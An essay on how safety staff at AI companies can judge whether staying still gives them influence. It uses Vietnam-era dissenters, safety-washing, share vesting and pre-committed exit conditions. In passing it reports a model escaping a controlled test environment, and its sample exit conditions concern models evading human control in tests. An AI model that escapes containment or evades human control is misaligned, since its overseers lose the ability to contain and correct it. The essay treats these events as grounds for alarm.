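Hirschman explained the officials' failure to resign by the power of the government they served. When an organization can do enormous harm, even slight influence over it seems worth keeping. He did not think this was only an excuse, and he wanted some enlightened officials to be spineless enough to still be inside when a disastrous crisis came. But he suspected that such governments usually have too many spineless officials. Staff at a company that could end human control of the future have an even stronger reason of this kind to stay, and so a stronger temptation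 to use it as an excuse.

The State Department has had an official procedure for objections, the Dissent Channel, since 1971. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2013), who had picketed the department over Vietnam, wrote that it had "a very poor record of accomplishment" and that its admirers were people who never used it. The writer also thought little of resignations, unless the person was senior and well informed and the press took notice. This is one veteran's opinion, but it is a reason not to assume that having a way to object means having influence.

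No public account describes a George Ball at an AI company, but a safety team is an obvious place for one, because raising the alarm is its job and colleagues expect it. Evan Hubinger could become one at Anthropic, since his colleagues know his estimate of the risk and may have got used to it. But he has published that estimate, whereas Ball argued in private while he held office, and colleagues can domesticate an objection more easily if nobody else hears it.

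### Lending the company a good name

Safety-washing means using safety work, or the people who do it, to make a company look more careful than it is. Thomson saw something similar in Washington, where the administration assigned its doubters to public relations because they seemed best able to soothe other doubters. One colleague, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days drafting replies to critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson himself had to write a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

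At AI companies, the clearest evidence concerns public reputation. Fortune noted that Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, had largely avoided the public criticism that departing researchers directed at OpenAI. A company may deserve such a reputation, so this doesn't prove safety-washing. But TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* contrasts this reputation with Anthropic's 2026 record, including the pledge it dropped in February and a model that escaped a controlled test environment in April.

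Even a warning can serve as an endorsement. Rediff's *Top AI Researcher Resigns From Anthropic, Alleges Reckless Race To Superintelligence* (2026) reported that when Hubinger confirmed that AI could kill everyone, he added that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". He had every right to say so if he thought it was true. But his praise was more convincing than any advertisement because he had just said that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

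The effect on recruits is plausible too. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already be taking too much of the field's safety talent. He also lists having many colleagues who share his concerns as a benefit of working there, so each such recruit gives the next one a reason to join. Any effect on regulators is much harder to trace, because a legislator who writes a milder bill after meeting a thoughtful safety team is unlikely to cite the meeting as the reason.

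Carlsmith answers the charge of false endorsement by saying that joining Anthropic signaled something true. He felt more comfortable there than he would have at some competitors, and his essay explained where he disagreed with the company. This is a good answer for people who read the whole essay, but many more will learn only that someone known for worrying about AI took the job. The engineer would do more to prevent a false impression by insisting on caveats when the sales staff quote her reports than by publishing an essay on her own website.

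### Work that drifts towards the product

A company can also keep an insider but change her job. Thomson noticed that as Vietnam became more important, senior generalists took over and "can-do guys" replaced the experts, who were mostly pessimistic. When OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in 2024, the members who remained moved to other research groups. But in 2026 Anthropic moved people from products and capabilities to security and alignment, so a transfer alone proves little. The engineer should ask whether her new post still lets her see the test results she stayed to see.

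Moderates' own proposals sometimes become part of the project they are trying to restrain. In late 1964 and early 1965, some officials who wanted peace and opposed bombing North Vietnam suggested sending ground troops to the South instead, to give the United States something to bargain with. Others who wanted peace opposed a land war, as did many in the military, and proposed bombing to force early negotiations. By late 1965 the United States was bombing the North and sending more troops to the South, and there were no negotiations. Similarly, if a tester argues that a model is too dangerous to sell but safe enough for the company's own researchers, the company could start using it internally in March and selling it in June.

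Safety research can serve the product more directly. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests) with their scores on tests of general ability, and found that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability and the computing power used in training. On those benchmarks, a company can present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety. Alignment and truthfulness were among the areas most affected. Tests of bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) were much less affected, while results on sycophancy and on help with weapons tended to get worse as models became more capable.

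The study dates from 2024, and a correlation between scores doesn't show that safety researchers caused any of the gains in ability. The correlation does give the engineer a reason to prefer problems that building a bigger model won't solve. Those who stay reply that nobody can make a dangerous technology safe without working on it. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* compares this work to testing a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't fully test without going to space. The argument justifies studying existing models closely, but it doesn't require the person who studies them to help sell them or build the next one.

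### Shares that arrive later

AI companies pay employees partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them in stages and lose the rest if they leave early. Suppose the company grants the engineer $4 million in shares over four years. After two years she owns half, but the price has tripled, so she would lose $6 million by resigning, compared with $4 million on her first day. If the price rose because the company's models became much more powerful, the same change that gave her more reason to be afraid also made it more expensive to leave.

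Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) treated as unusual. It noted that others who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had done so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. This pattern fits the suspicion that vesting delays resignations but doesn't prove it, because the article only presumes that their stock had vested, and people may also need years to become worried.

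Carlsmith's response is to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose their value. This works only if he does it before the money arrives, because a mortgage that depends on the next two years of shares would give him a reason to stay.

### Signs she can check

An insider can't reliably sense these changes, particularly if Arendt was right that the job erodes judgment. But most of the changes show up in her calendar, inbox and pay statements.

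| What she looks up | Reassuring | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| The last decision she changed | It has a date, and a leader had wanted the opposite | She can name only changes that cost the company nothing |
| Her last objection in writing | It concerned the latest model and went above her manager | She "raised it informally", or is saving it |
| Who can predict her objections | Colleagues sometimes ask what she found before they decide | They make the joke before she speaks |
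| What the company says in public about safety | She has had a claim corrected | It relies on her name or reports, and she has never asked for a change |
| How she spent last month | Mostly testing models she fears | Mostly reassuring customers, recruits or officials |
| Her reason for not leaving yet | A particular decision she expects to affect | The next vesting date |

If the company could make the same public claims without her, she is at least not lending it much credibility. If it could not, her value to its reputation gives her some power to insist on accuracy, and the worst position is to have that power and never use it.

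A single worrying answer is weak evidence, since an engineer may have changed nothing this quarter because the company did nothing reckless. After several in a row, she should ask whether she would apply for this job today, knowing what she knows about it, rather than her usual question of whether she could still do some good.

### Exit conditions

An exit condition is an observable event that an insider decides in advance will make her resign. "I'll leave if the company becomes reckless" doesn't qualify, because she would have to judge whether the company was reckless when she had the most reason to decide that it wasn't. A usable condition is specific enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened, and it concerns something she will see herself. She writes it down before she needs it and tells someone outside the company, so that she would have to explain dropping it.

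Some researchers have left over events of this kind. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon that, according to NDTV, permitted "killer drones". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, citing "deep reservations" about its emerging advertising strategy. Neither report mentions a condition for leaving that the researcher had set beforehand, but either event could have served as one because nobody could dispute that it had happened.

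In August 2026 the blogger lovkush described making a similar suggestion to an Anthropic capabilities researcher at a house party, though he admits he remembers the conversation badly. He proposed that employees publish their personal red lines. The researcher objected that people would copy a standard statement with no consequences. The blogger then suggested that employees state publicly every six months that they had reflected and decided to stay or leave, and finally that they have a private conversation twice a year. The researcher could find no good reason to refuse this last proposal, but the two parted without exchanging contact details.

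The invented engineer could write three conditions:

1. The company releases a model, or lets its researchers start using one, after my team has reported in writing that it evaded human control in a test, and before my team has retested a repair or an outside reviewer has examined the model.
2. In the next 12 months I make ten written objections to things a leader wants to do, and I can't name one that changed a release, a test or a training run.
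3. The company forbids me to state my own estimate of the danger, or repeats a public claim about its tests 30 days after I have told it in writing that the claim is false.

She gives the list to a friend at the research institute, who will ask her about it every three months. She doesn't have to reveal anything confidential, because she only needs to tell him that the second condition has been met.

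None of the conditions concerns the chief executive's opinions. She already knows that he would welcome succession, and he could pursue it without ever stating that aim in an order. The company's handling of a model that has evaded control is better evidence.

Losing fewer than ten objections in a row would be weak evidence that she lacks influence. Suppose she has a 20 per cent chance of winning each objection, the rate at which staying was worthwhile in the earlier example. She would lose five in a row about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), and ten in a row about 11 per cent of the time. If she has become a tame dissenter who wins 5 per cent, she would lose ten in a row about 60 per cent of the time. Under the condition, an influential engineer would wrongly leave about one time in nine, and a tame one would wrongly stay about four times in ten. These figures assume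 that the outcomes are independent, but a chief executive who has made up his mind may reject several objections for the same reason.

### How the conditions can fail

The engineer can reinterpret her conditions when the time comes. A one-afternoon retest will seem to her to meet them, and a small change in the schedule will seem a victory. Thomson thought that officials who had taken part in a chain of decisions found it ever harder to change their minds, because that meant repudiating all the earlier ones. An engineer who has helped release ten models has the same difficulty. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which shows that a company can rewrite even a published rule when it becomes inconvenient, and an individual can rewrite her own conditions with much less embarrassment.

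Her friend can't force her to resign, but he can insist on a rule that she may tighten a condition at any time and may loosen one only at a quarterly meeting, when none is close to being met.

A better objection to this rule is that the engineer might discover that a condition was mistaken. Carlsmith left room for a similar change of mind. He planned to keep in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic, but he declined to promise that nothing he learned at the company would bring him closer to his colleagues' views, because he saw no strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions. If the engineer does find a mistake, she should be able to explain it to her friend or, if the explanation depends on secrets, to a colleague with the same access and the same fears. A change of mind that she can't explain to either of them is more likely to come from loyalty or her shares than from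 evidence.

Events may also move too fast for any of this. By TNW's account, the six months to June 2026 included Anthropic's dropped commitment, the escaped model and a White House order that forced two of the company's strongest models offline worldwide. A quarterly conversation is slow by comparison. Designers of company safety policies have a similar problem with tripwires, the model abilities meant to trigger stricter precautions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes developers guessing where to set them and revising the guesses as they learn. It also suggests cheap tests that a model would fail well before it failed an expensive test of the dangerous ability itself.

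The engineer can copy both ideas. Her first condition is met when a model evades control in a test, which should happen before one does so in the world, and she can revise her list after each new model as well as every three months. If a system is already escaping, however, resigning won't help. She should raise the alarm, call whoever can shut it down, and think about her job afterwards.

The hardest objection is that a fixed rule may require her to leave when she is most needed. Her first condition is met when the company is about to use a model that has evaded control, and she may be one of the few people who understand how. This is the crisis for which Hirschman wanted someone to have stayed. But the company has just overruled her on the clearest evidence she is ever likely to have, so to stay, she needs a reason to think it will listen to weaker evidence next month. Outsiders would also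 learn more from her departure at that moment than at any other, even if she could say only that she had left over a safety decision.

She could allow herself one 30-day postponement if she tells her friend which decision she expects to change in that time. Or she could stop work without resigning. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge under which signers at every leading company, instead of resigning, would stop working on more capable models for a set number of months, perhaps by taking a holiday or a sabbatical. An engineer who took such leave alone would have far less effect, and her employer might refuse it. But the company could still call her back to explain what she had found, and she would learn whether it was willing to wait for her.
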